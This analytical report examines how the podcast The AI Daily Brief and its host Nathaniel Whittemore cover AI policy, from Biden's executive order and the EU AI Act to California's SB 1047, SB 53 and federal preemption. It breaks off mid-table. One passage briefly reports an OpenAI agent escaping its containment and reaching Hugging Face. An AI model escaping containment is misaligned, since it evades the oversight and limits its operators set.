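# How The AI Daily Brief covers AI regulation and policy

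## The show, its host and the evidence for its stance

*The AI Daily Brief* is a daily podcast and YouTube show of news and commentary about artificial intelligence. Its host, Nathaniel Whittemore, is a podcaster and entrepreneur who goes by his initials, NLW, on air. He started the show in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His episodes cover most of the large fights over AI policy: President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act, the California safety bill SB 1047, Washington's efforts to override state AI laws, controls on selling advanced chips to China, and the 2026 disputes over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day).

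Most episodes are about products, companies and work, and policy comes up when it makes news. A single episode often won't make clear whether Whittemore is for or against regulating AI, because much of what he says is other people's writing, read aloud. He does have views, some of them strong, but listeners have to separate his own words from the ones he is reading.

### From The AI Breakdown to The AI Daily Brief

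Whittemore's show was first called The AI Breakdown. The catalogue of *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)* includes a 13-minute episode from 17 April 2023 on the AI strategies of six big technology companies. Whittemore changed the name during 2024. Episode descriptions from that May still have the old name next to a newsletter address with the new one, and by August they use the new name throughout. Episodes have also become longer, from under twenty minutes for many in 2023 to between 26 and 34 minutes in late summer 2026.

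Whittemore explained the format on Modern CTO's *Uncovering the Ethical Dilemmas of AI with Nathaniel Whittemore, Founder at Superintelligent*, an interview from around mid-2024. He publishes six days a week. Three to five short headlines fill roughly the first five minutes, and then he goes deeper into one main story. In some weekend episodes, he reads one or two published essays and discusses them. A new bill may therefore get thirty seconds among the headlines or fifteen minutes as the main story. When he doesn't discuss the merits of a headline item, we can infer very little about his view of it.

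He also said that for his older crypto podcast, a researcher in Australia compiled an overnight dossier of events, quotations and tweets. He prepared less formally for the AI show, opening the day's stories in browser tabs, thinking for a couple of minutes about what to say, and then talking through them. In both shows he relies on commentary from Twitter, so that listeners hear three or four interpretations of a piece of news and the merits of each. That is the closest he came in the interview to claiming neutrality, and a promise to present several interpretations still leaves him free to say which he prefers.

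The crypto podcast is The Breakdown, which Whittemore started in 2019. His biography on Modern CTO calls it the world's biggest daily crypto podcast and says that Blockworks, a crypto media company, acquired it. He therefore came to AI policy after years of covering another young technology that was often in conflict with American regulators. In the interview, he complained that crypto had become a partisan issue and that American progressives had lately tended to treat big technology companies as enemies. He was pleased to see Senator Bernie Sanders argue for using AI's productivity gains to give workers a four-day week. Whether or not that was the right policy, Whittemore thought debating it was a much more useful political conversation than asking whether AI can be stopped.

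The interview doesn't quite show that Whittemore is a libertarian. Its host, Joel Beasley, said he didn't want government hampering the free market, but that was one remark in a long speech that ended with robots and utopia. Whittemore answered "Absolutely" and moved on to whether people can find meaning without work. He was politely keeping the conversation going, so his answer isn't good evidence of his position on regulation.

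### What he sells and who pays

Whittemore runs a company, Superintelligent, and advertises it on the show. Superintelligent opened in April 2024 as a library of more than 300 video tutorials on using AI. By January 2025 it was selling companies an "agent readiness" audit, which assesses how prepared they are to use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In March 2026 he described assessments, conducted by voice agents, that compare a company's AI maturity with industry benchmarks. By late summer the company also offered training courses for executives. Whittemore also sells an ad-free version of the podcast, for $2.99 a month according to its Apple Podcasts listing.

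All of these products do better when companies adopt AI quickly and worry about falling behind. It is less clear which regulations would serve his interests, though a rule that kept strong models off the market would presumably hurt his business, and one that reassured nervous corporate buyers might help it. His interest is clearest on training, because he sells upskilling. In The AI Daily Brief's *The Coming AI Rules Battle* (2026), he reviewed a White House plan for AI legislation, complained that its section on workers was vague, and called for a mass nationwide upskilling effort. He may well be right about that.

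The outside sponsors have mixed interests in AI regulation. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, advises companies on AI. Blitzy sells a platform on which thousands of AI agents write software for large firms. AIUC promotes AIUC-1, a private safety standard for AI agents, and companies whose agents meet it can advertise the certificate. In the March 2026 episode, Whittemore read an advertisement presenting AIUC-1 as the first real standard of its kind. Some minutes later, he told listeners that the White House wanted to regulate AI through existing agencies and industry-led standards, with no new federal regulator. A private standards business has an obvious stake in that choice, but he did not connect the policy to the advertisement. By contrast, the sponsors have also included Vanta and Drata, which sell compliance software and presumably benefit from more regulation.

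Two other sponsors are relevant because of when they advertised. The October 2023 episode on Biden's executive order advertised "web3 with a16z crypto", a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the same advertisement ran in Whittemore's descriptions that November and December. Earlier that October, the firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, had published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which attacked the idea of slowing technology down. In August 2024, while California's legislature was debating SB 1047, Whittemore's episodes on the bill advertised Venice, a chatbot service marketed as private and "uncensored". Around that time, he told Modern CTO that he had been using Venice more, and he praised its founder, the crypto entrepreneur Erik Voorhees, for his principles.

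Sponsorship of this kind shows a financial interest but does not by itself prove influence. Stronger evidence would be that Whittemore changed how he treated a subject when a sponsor arrived or left, or that he treated a sponsor's opponents worse than others do. The Venice advertisement also ran in October 2024 on episodes about the Nobel Prizes and AI agents, so it looks like part of an ordinary block of advertising rather than one bought for the SB 1047 debate. In the same week as Andreessen's manifesto, Whittemore gave a weekend episode to a rebuttal of it by the journalist Steven Levy and an essay by Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt calling for an international panel on AI safety. He would have been less likely to choose those pieces if Andreessen's firm controlled his coverage.

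### What he has said about risk and regulation in general

His fullest general statement is in The AI Daily Brief's *AI Optimism vs. AI Pessimism* (14 July 2026). He opened with an Anthropic advertisement that begins with a burning building and gravestones before turning hopeful. He called the ad "spectacularly tone deaf" and blamed AI companies' long-standing habit of dwelling on the dangers of their own products.

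He then went through the history of open letters about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to step in if the companies refused. Whittemore says the letter failed because the risks it described had no visible connection to what the technology could then do. He also objects to the signatories. He said that the only Nobel laureate on such letters is usually Geoffrey Hinton, and that the experts are typically bloggers who have made careers of turning science fiction into prophecies of doom. That description is unfair to the 2023 letter, whose signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field.

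Whittemore did not dismiss catastrophe outright. He said most people don't think it out of the question, but he objected to starting the conversation from a place "completely unmoored from reality". He liked another petition, *We Must Act*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab produced and sixteen Nobel laureates signed. It warns that AI may transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, and asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare. He read it out in full and stopped to praise the words "may" and "could" as humble. The statement calls for "guardrails" without naming any, and he approved of it largely because it offers no fixed prescription. On jobs, he puts himself "fully in the camp" of those who expect AI to create more work than it destroys, though he thinks the transition will be hard.

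Anthropic's Mythos model had drawn a similar verdict in April. Anthropic had judged it too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to selected partners. The AI Daily Brief's *Should We Be Scared of Anthropic's Mythos?* (2026), the newsletter edition of that day's episode, treats the capability as real and the alignment researchers' concerns as substantive. It adds that people who play down AI's power will do more economic harm than powerful models will. It answers no to the question in its title, saying that "fear serves no one" and that people should be thoughtful and diligent instead.

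Whittemore's closest thing to a theory of regulation is in the Spotify description of "How We Deal With Rogue AI", the 27 August 2026 episode of *The AI Daily Brief*. An OpenAI agent had escaped its containment, and the incident had reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the description, he argued that effective safeguards must grow out of observed problems, not "imagined futures". People who want rules in advance would answer that the first bad failure might be too large to learn from afterwards. The incident complicates both positions. Researchers had worried for years about AI systems getting out of their test environments, and for most of that time it was an imagined future. But then it happened, people investigated it, and they now have something definite to fix, which is how Whittemore thinks the process should go.

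These statements show that the host believes AI is very powerful, dislikes talking about it in terms of fear, and wants rules to follow evidence. But they are general and all date from 2026, so they don't establish what he thought of a particular bill in 2024, which someone with these views could have supported or opposed.

### Reading a stance from a news show

The evidence varies in strength. Episode titles and descriptions are useful for seeing how the show frames a subject. The description of a May 2026 episode, "Is AI Doom Going Out of Style?", said the doom narrative "may finally be cracking", and the word "finally" suggests some impatience. But descriptions are also written to attract listeners, and they don't all lean the same way. The description of a January episode about the AI company heads at Davos ends by warning that disruption is near and "society is not ready". The descriptions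 also refer to NLW in the third person, so he may not write them himself.

Whittemore's choice of quotations shows which views he selects for the show. In November 2023 he devoted a whole episode to two opinion pieces, one for self-regulation and one against it, which is about as balanced as a selection can be. The balance is usually harder to judge. A long quotation doesn't necessarily mean he agrees with a view, since he may be reading it out because it is popular or funny, or because he is about to disagree with it.

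Only Whittemore's own statements, the judgements he gives in his own voice, count as evidence of what he thinks, and even these need checking. The available transcripts are machine-made and lose quotation marks, so it can be hard to tell where a tweet ends and his own words begin. They also garble names, turning Anders Sandberg, who signed the Stanford statement, into "Andrew", and they lose tone of voice. In the July episode, he calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, "entirely grounded and realistic". In context he is almost certainly being sarcastic, but someone searching the text for his opinion of the book would conclude the opposite. Quotations in the newsletter can also be mistaken for Whittemore's words. The passage just before the verdict on Mythos, which calls the model "a tool, not a god", is by the writer Daniel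 Jeffries, though readers could easily take it for Whittemore's.

The most misleading source is the list of machine-generated "insights" that a transcript site prints above the text. One of those for the July episode is that the most credible AI policy interventions are non-prescriptive. Whittemore was discussing the public's response to the Stanford statement, not how governments should make policy. He said the statement may be finding more resonance partly because it is less prescriptive than earlier petitions.

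With those cautions, the same four questions can go to every policy fight he has covered:

1. Does he treat the risk as real? Job losses, cyberattacks and human extinction need separate answers, since he plainly doesn't rate them alike.
2. Does he favour binding rules? Wanting a "conversation", a standard or more research is compatible with wanting a law, but it isn't the same thing.
3. Which level of government does he prefer? Someone can oppose a state bill because it is a bad bill, or because he thinks the job belongs to Congress.
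4. Whom does he quote on each side, and does he give each side its best advocates or its silliest ones?

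## Biden's executive order, its repeal and the EU AI Act

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, when Whittemore's show was about six months old. Whittemore released an episode the same day, "Biden's AI Executive Order: Everything You Need to Know". On the eve of the order, he had surveyed American policy in "The State of AI Regulation in the USA". For these two episodes, and for nearly everything else he made about the order, its repeal and the EU AI Act, this report relies only on a title or a short description.

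### Washington before the order

On 12 April 2023, within its first weeks, The AI Daily Brief ran "Should the US Gov't Have to Review and License AI Tools?", an episode about the Biden administration's request for public comments on AI rules. The episode description compares the idea to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines before companies can sell them. The comparison made the proposal sound more drastic than it was, because the request was mostly about audits and certification.

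In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to regulate his industry. Whittemore titled that week's recap "Are OpenAI Trying for Regulatory Capture?" Regulatory capture means companies bending regulation to their own advantage, and the suspicion was that OpenAI could afford a licence and its smaller rivals could not. The recap also covered a letter to the Senate on open-source AI from Stability AI, one of those rivals.

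Keegan (2023), a journalist who annotated the White House's summary of the order for The Markup, read Altman's testimony more generously, as a sign that some executives "have practically begged for regulation". He also pointed to surveys in which most Americans wanted it. Both readings could be right, because Altman could have believed in the danger and also noticed the advantage to his company. People who favour rules usually answer the worry about regulatory capture by proposing a threshold so high that small companies never reach it, which is roughly what Biden did.

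Whittemore is more sceptical in his description of Senator Chuck Schumer's September summit with technology executives. The title gives the combined wealth in the room as $550 billion and adds "Did Anything Get Done?" But his doubt is about whether Congress can act, and many people who wanted a law shared it.

### What Biden required

Four days before the signing, Whittemore suggested in a preview that the White House would work through procurement. The government is such a large customer that the tests it requires of its suppliers can become the standard for everyone. This was a sensible guess, and procurement did matter, but Whittemore didn't anticipate the strongest provision. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over private industry, to make AI companies report to the government.

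The duty applied to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than outside researchers thought any released model had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the trained model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order did not let officials block the training or release of a model, whereas the FDA can refuse to approve a drug.

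Most of the other instructions were for federal agencies. According to Lawfare's guide, the order has eight subsections on safety and security alone, covering subjects from critical infrastructure to powerful models that anyone can download. Biden also told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, and other parts of the order dealt with privacy, civil rights and work.

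On the day of Biden's executive order, Whittemore went through the White House fact sheet. That was the quickest way to get an episode out, but it meant starting from the administration's own account of what mattered. The fact sheet puts the reporting requirement near the top but doesn't give the threshold, so it is hard to tell whether the rule will reach a few companies or thousands. The episode's title presents it as an explanation but doesn't indicate which provisions he welcomed, doubted or skipped.

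Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, made a fuller defence in Brookings' *Unpacking President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence*. She liked the order's breadth. It dealt with harms that people already faced, such as software that helps decide who gets a mortgage or whom the police suspect, and it had a substantial section on workers, which covered employers' use of AI to monitor them. She also thought it showed other countries that the United States was finally taking a position.

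She said that much of the order was guidance and that it mainly bound federal agencies, while the systems people worry about most belong to private companies and are often too opaque to inspect. She wasn't sure that ordinary people would look for a watermark or that they knew when AI had made a decision about them. Her interviewer called the guidelines voluntary, which was fair for most of the order, but the reports on large models were mandatory. Her biggest reservation was that unless Congress passed a law, the order would lose its force under a new president or amid "a new wave of other issues".

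Whittemore aired the more basic objection, that government should let the industry police itself, on 25 November, when he read two opposing pieces from The Hill, a Washington newspaper. The headline of the piece favouring regulation called underregulating technology "a relic of the 90s". In February 2024 he gave another weekend episode to an essay by one of Biden's senior economic advisers on the rules needed for the AI boom to treat workers fairly. So the show did present the administration's case, at least on jobs, the subject on which he most often calls for government action.

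### The repeal and the AI Action Plan

Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel the order. Two days after the election, Whittemore published "The Implications of Trump's Win for AI", built around three news articles: one on what the result could mean for regulation, one on Trump, Elon Musk, AI and crypto, and one on the fight over open-source AI. He had also discussed open source in his May 2023 recap and a September 2023 episode on Falcon 180B, a large open model. It seems to have been one of the topics he regularly used to introduce federal policy, and opponents of regulation had some of their best arguments on it, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

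Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with about 70 others. Three days later he signed a short replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, the replacement directed agencies to review the work they had done under Biden's order.

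How much the country lost through the repeal is debatable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, stressed that Biden's order had started regulatory work to give the government better data about the most advanced models. Its director, Eric Gastfriend, said in a statement reported by Fortune (2025) that agencies froze that work immediately after the repeal. He called the new order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. The law firm Mintz (2025) considered the repeal "to some degree a symbolic first move" and pointed to more than 60 studies and other pieces of work connected with the old order.

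Mintz is right about the studies, because repealing the order couldn't undo work that was already written. But the reports from companies were useful only if they kept coming. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make them quarterly but never finished it. Losing those reports reduced oversight, though the reporting system was still incomplete.

The administration published its full strategy, the AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. Its stated aim, quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". O'Brien and Swenson (2025), in *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*, treated it as partly a gift to the industry and partly an attack on "woke AI", meaning chatbots with a supposed liberal bias. Their description omits much of the plan, including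 the worker training, high-security data centres and tighter export controls listed in Just Security's summary. The plan also kept a role for government in testing advanced models for national security risks, so some of the concerns behind the compulsory reports remained after the administration had dropped the reports themselves.

The titles and descriptions don't show whether Whittemore saw all this as a loss of safeguards, a gain for industry or a change of emphasis. Eight days before the repeal, his weekend reading was an article in which Anthropic's chief executive urged Trump to keep America ahead of China. By the end of the month he was covering the reaction to DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap model had rattled American investors. A daily news show could easily have passed quickly over the end of a reporting rule amid such news, but whether his did is unknown.

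Whittemore later aired an argument about what executive orders can and can't do. In the March 2026 episode on the White House's plan for AI legislation, The AI Daily Brief quoted Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Action Plan. Ball distinguished the legislative plan from an executive order by calling it "the opening move in a long, multidimensional public negotiation" over a law. Turner Lee, who is on the other side of politics, had made a similar point in 2023.

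### Europe's AI Act

The European Union chose legislation from the start. Its AI Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The main requirement for chatbots and deepfakes is disclosure, and the great majority of other systems face no new rules.

Whittemore made the Act his main story on 15 June 2023, in The AI Daily Brief's *EU Passes AI Act, But Generative AI Provisions Remain Controversial* (2023). The title was premature, because the European Parliament's vote the day before, 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, opened negotiations with the member states, according to CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch*, more carefully described the vote as approval of the Parliament's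 "preferred version". Some details changed before the Act entered into force in August 2024. Whittemore's description lists live facial recognition among the banned uses, but the final law lets police use it in some circumstances.

In the same description, the Act bans some things and makes "a whole slew of other things require registration". Registration is among the lighter duties. A company selling a high-risk system also has to manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee it. These duties are the expensive ones, and someone who knew only about registration would struggle to see why companies objected so strongly or why supporters thought the law would protect anyone.

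The biggest arguments were about generative AI, as the description says. The European Commission had drafted the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and organised it around uses. A general-purpose model has no single use, so critics said that regulating the model itself abandoned this approach and would burden Europe's few promising AI companies. Supporters replied that only the developer can test the model properly or document what went into it. They argued that if the duties fell solely on the small firms that build products on top of the model, those firms would be responsible for faults they couldn't find.

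In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these models in place of binding rules. Whittemore's episode on self-regulation came out about a week later, but both articles in it were American and its description doesn't mention Europe.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It would require every developer of a general-purpose model to provide documentation. The most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, would also need safety testing and incident reports. Whittemore's episode of 12 December included "tension around the EU AI Act" as a headline before a main story on start-ups' trouble raising money. Some governments still had objections, and The Law Bytes Podcast's *Luca Bertuzzi on the Making of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) dates the member states' agreement to early February.

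In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, the most expensive part of the law, from August 2026 to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Many transparency duties stayed on schedule. The law firm Paul, Weiss discussed the change on its own podcast as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws. Stephen Forte, who hosts the YPO Technology Network AI Brief for business leaders, thought the EU was deliberately enforcing the cheap rules while companies prepared for the costly ones. The verdict on his show was that "Europe did not blink". That seems generous for a delay of sixteen months or more, and critics could fairly call the delay an admission that the EU had legislated too early. The Commission defended it by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't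 ready. No known episode of Whittemore's is mainly about the delay.

His descriptions don't compare Europe with the United States either, although their rules differ sharply. Biden's reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months before Trump ended it by signing an order, while Europe needed a new law just to postpone its rules. Europe's threshold for the most powerful models was also a tenth of Biden's.

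Some of the Act's high-risk rules are consistent with Whittemore's later principle that safeguards should grow out of observed problems. They respond to harms that had already happened, such as the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm that helped to brand thousands of innocent families as benefit cheats. The duties on the most powerful models depend much more on forecasts, so they would most plausibly conflict with his principle.

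## State AI laws, from SB 1047 to federal preemption

Like Europe's duties on the most powerful models, California's SB 1047 depended on forecasts. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 to prevent disasters that no AI system had yet caused. In 2026, Whittemore said that safeguards should grow out of observed problems. If he already believed that in 2024, he had a good reason to oppose the bill. He made at least three episodes about it that summer and autumn, but their titles and descriptions are more guarded than outright opposition.

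### What SB 1047 would have required

Most state AI bills deal with what a system produces, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions, but SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies build the system, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, explained. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's reporting rule.

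The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training such a model. They would also have had to test, before release, whether the model could help cause "critical harms", such as mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, summed up most of this in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it", though the ban on unsafe releases went further than requiring a policy.

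The developer also had to be able to shut the model down. This alarmed people who work on open-weight models, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. But if someone spent less than $10 million adapting a published model, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the adapted version wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Supporters wanted this because stripping the safety training out of an open model is cheap. It also meant that a company like Meta, which gives its models away, had to answer for changes other people made to them.

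WFDD's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* summarizes the bill as making AI companies legally liable for harms caused by AI. The bill was narrower, letting California's attorney general sue developers who broke their duties under it. The largest penalties would have applied only if the breach caused serious harm or an imminent threat. Those penalties for a first violation were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

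### Three episodes on SB 1047

Whittemore (2024) spent 26 minutes on the bill on 9 August in *SB1047*, whose full title is "SB1047: The World's Most Important and Problematic AI Policy Debate". Strictly, "problematic" describes the debate, but it also looks like a verdict against the bill. He may have meant that the bill was bad, that it was well meant but badly drafted, or that people were arguing about it badly. The intended meaning isn't clear from the episode description, which lists "the arguments from both sides", with advocates who see necessary guardrails and critics who fear for innovation, but names nobody in either camp.

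There was some truth in the last of these. The newsletter Transformer pointed out the same day that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, had attacked the bill in an opinion piece without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz, which was leading the campaign against it, had invested in her start-up. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose biggest donor was Google, another opponent, had also written against the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported it, writing that failing to pass its basic measures would be a "historic mistake". Supporters had interests too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* covered the bill sympathetically, and the Center's sister organisation had co-sponsored it.

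Amendments made a week later may have removed some of what Whittemore found problematic in the bill on 9 August. Anthropic had offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited civil penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. On 15 August a State Assembly committee passed the bill with large amendments that met many of these demands.

Whittemore returned to the bill on 21 August, after Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against it. Unsigned notes on The AI Daily Brief's *Nancy Pelosi vs. California AI Bill SP 1047* (2024) give the arguments in more detail, but they are someone else's summary and get the bill's name wrong. Most of the opposition's case came from a letter by California members of Congress, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. They complained that the bill relied on standards that NIST, the federal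 standards agency, hadn't written yet, and thought its threshold based on computing power would be obsolete by the time the law took effect, although the bill let a state agency revise that figure from 2027. They also thought Wiener had put hypothetical existential risks ahead of misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Whittemore later made a similar complaint about "imagined futures", but in the notes that objection comes from the letter, not from him.

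The notes give a weak example when they claim that Meta held back models from Europe because of similar regulation. Meta's complaint that summer was mostly about privacy law and whether it could train on Europeans' posts, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The supporters come off worse in these notes. Wiener calls his opponents' story "untrue", and safety advocates accuse the industry of wanting no regulation at all. The reply is that the safety groups are also well funded and lobbying hard. No supporter explains why a company should have to check whether its model can help someone make a bioweapon, though perhaps the note-taker left that out. The notes end by describing the legislative fight as political education that produces better policy, and as a rehearsal for a federal debate after the election. If the notes are accurate, Whittemore cared more about having the debate than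 about which side won.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Earlier that month he had told a Salesforce conference that it could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. In his veto message, he put more weight on the objection that the bill singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He feared a "false sense of security", quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

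These two objections conflict, because a law that also covered dangerous uses of small models would have burdened far more companies than SB 1047, which applied only to those that could spend $100 million on a single model. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a press release from Wiener's California State Senate office.

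The description of Whittemore's *Newsom Vetoes SB-1047, Sending Controversial AI Regulation Fight National* mentions both "disappointment and celebration" over the veto. Proponents of the bill saw "a missed opportunity for oversight", while critics thought the bill would stifle innovation. The description leaves out Newsom's point about small models. The title was half right as a forecast. Congress did take up AI regulation in 2025, but mainly to decide whether states should be able to legislate at all, and California still passed a new law first.

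### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener turned many of their recommendations into SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents it as good for both innovation and public safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the "weaker sequel".

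Under SB 53, large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who report safety concerns. The law doesn't require a shutdown capability or an outside auditor, or forbid developers to release a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model whose training compute cost $100 million could have brought a $10 million fine.

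Whittemore's coverage of SB 53 includes one partly wrong sentence in The AI Daily Brief's newsletter of 23 March 2026. It calls the law the country's first on frontier AI and lists whistleblower protections, incident reporting and "chatbot guardrails for minors" among its provisions. The chatbot rules come from another California law, SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. The sentence also leaves out SB 53's main requirement, published safety plans.

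The newsletter then covers New York's RAISE Act, a similar law from December 2025, and reports that OpenAI and Google had called such state laws "manageable" or "emerging" models in the absence of a federal law. This is much milder than the alarm of August 2024. SB 53 also fits Whittemore's later principle better than SB 1047 did, because someone has to collect the observations and companies don't always volunteer them.

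### The moratorium and the December order

While Wiener was working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress were trying to use federal law to stop states from enforcing laws like it, which is called preemption. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, made a deal with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas to cut the moratorium to five years and tie it to $500 million in new federal AI funding.

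Blackburn then backed out of the deal. She said that without federal privacy rules, the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment she sponsored with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The margin exaggerates opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it after the deal collapsed.

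President Trump tried again without Congress on 11 December 2025, signing an order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025) points out that a president can't override state laws himself, so he had to apply pressure in other ways. Kennedys' *A short primer on President Trump’s executive order* describes the plan as challenging state laws, writing new federal rules to displace them and withholding federal money from states that persisted. *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, 2025) notes that state laws on children and on state governments' own use of AI were safe.

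It is unclear what Whittemore said about the moratorium or the order at the time. He discussed preemption in March 2026, when the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the president couldn't do himself. Charlie Bullock, a guest on the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast (2026), said people had known since the December order that the framework was coming.

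### "The Coming AI Rules Battle"

Whittemore covered the framework on 23 March, in the second half of a 27-minute episode. He started with public opinion, using polls from Blue Rose Research, where David Shor is head of data science. Whittemore didn't mention that Shor is a well-known Democratic strategist. Voters ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. Whittemore said AI already ranked above climate change, abortion and guns. In the newsletter, AI is ahead of those issues only in how fast its importance is rising.

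Most of the poll's figures were about work. Of those polled, 77% worried that AI would eliminate entire industries, and 79% worried about jobs for young people. Just over half feared that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, while 56% feared losing one because of AI. It is odd that the second figure is higher, since anyone who fears losing a job to AI also fears losing a job. Mentioning AI in the question probably made people more anxious. Whittemore read out both figures without remarking on the discrepancy.

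Whittemore was more careful with another question. Blue Rose had asked whether the government's priority as AI grows should be to fund new jobs and basic benefits such as healthcare, even if that limited tech companies' profits, or to keep innovating so that America outcompetes the world. The first option won easily, and by two to one among Trump voters. Whittemore said the phrasing was "extremely likely to get this sort of response", and he was right, because only the first option offers respondents a personal benefit, and at someone else's expense. The newsletter repeats the two-to-one result without his warning.

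He also took a three-to-one preference for creating jobs over direct income support as a sign that voters aren't keen on a universal basic income, though they may only have liked jobs better. The polls show support for doing something for workers, which Whittemore wanted anyway, but they offer little evidence about the rest of the dispute over AI rules. None of the questions he cited covered whether states or Washington should regulate AI, or whether companies should have to test dangerous models.

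Blackburn had released her own bill shortly before the White House did. Its full name, given in the notes to Paul Weiss' *The Race to Regulate AI in America*, is contorted so that the initials spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. Whittemore called it a "behemoth" and a "tome", said it was 291 pages long, and suggested that she was trying to lead the conversation. He didn't describe any provisions himself, relying instead on Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who wrote that the bill would make European technocrats "blush with envy" and would be a trial lawyer's dream. Whittemore presented this as a summary of how many people had responded. He left out that Blackburn had led the vote against the moratorium eight months earlier because she wanted federal protections first, which makes a long federal bill from her look less opportunistic.

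He went through the White House's four-page document section by section. He thought the promise that AI companies would pay for their own power was among the least controversial parts, and he called the copyright section a delicate balancing act. He gave a sympathetic account of the case for using existing regulators instead of "some new mega-agency". His harshest criticism was that the government was doing too little on worker training, where he said the administration had "absolutely no idea" what its proposals would mean in practice.

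Whittemore gave his clearest judgement on a state measure while discussing free speech. A New York bill would let people sue over bad legal or medical advice from a chatbot, and he said an overly heavy-handed version could be "extremely damaging" because so many people now use AI to understand their medical bills and diagnoses. That worry is reasonable, but the newsletter links to a Reuters story whose headline describes a narrower bill, one that bars chatbots from "posing as lawyers". The newsletter also says the White House's free-speech section would effectively prohibit the New York bill. By Whittemore's own account, however, that section restrains only the federal government, so Congress would need preemption to stop New York.

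Ten named people react to the two proposals in the episode:

| Voice | On the White House framework | On Blackburn's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball, former Trump adviser | For, quoted three times | – |
| Jon Schweppe, former Trump official | For the child-safety section | – |
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | For, not quoted | Against, not quoted |
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican senator | "Welcomed" it, prefers her own bill | For |
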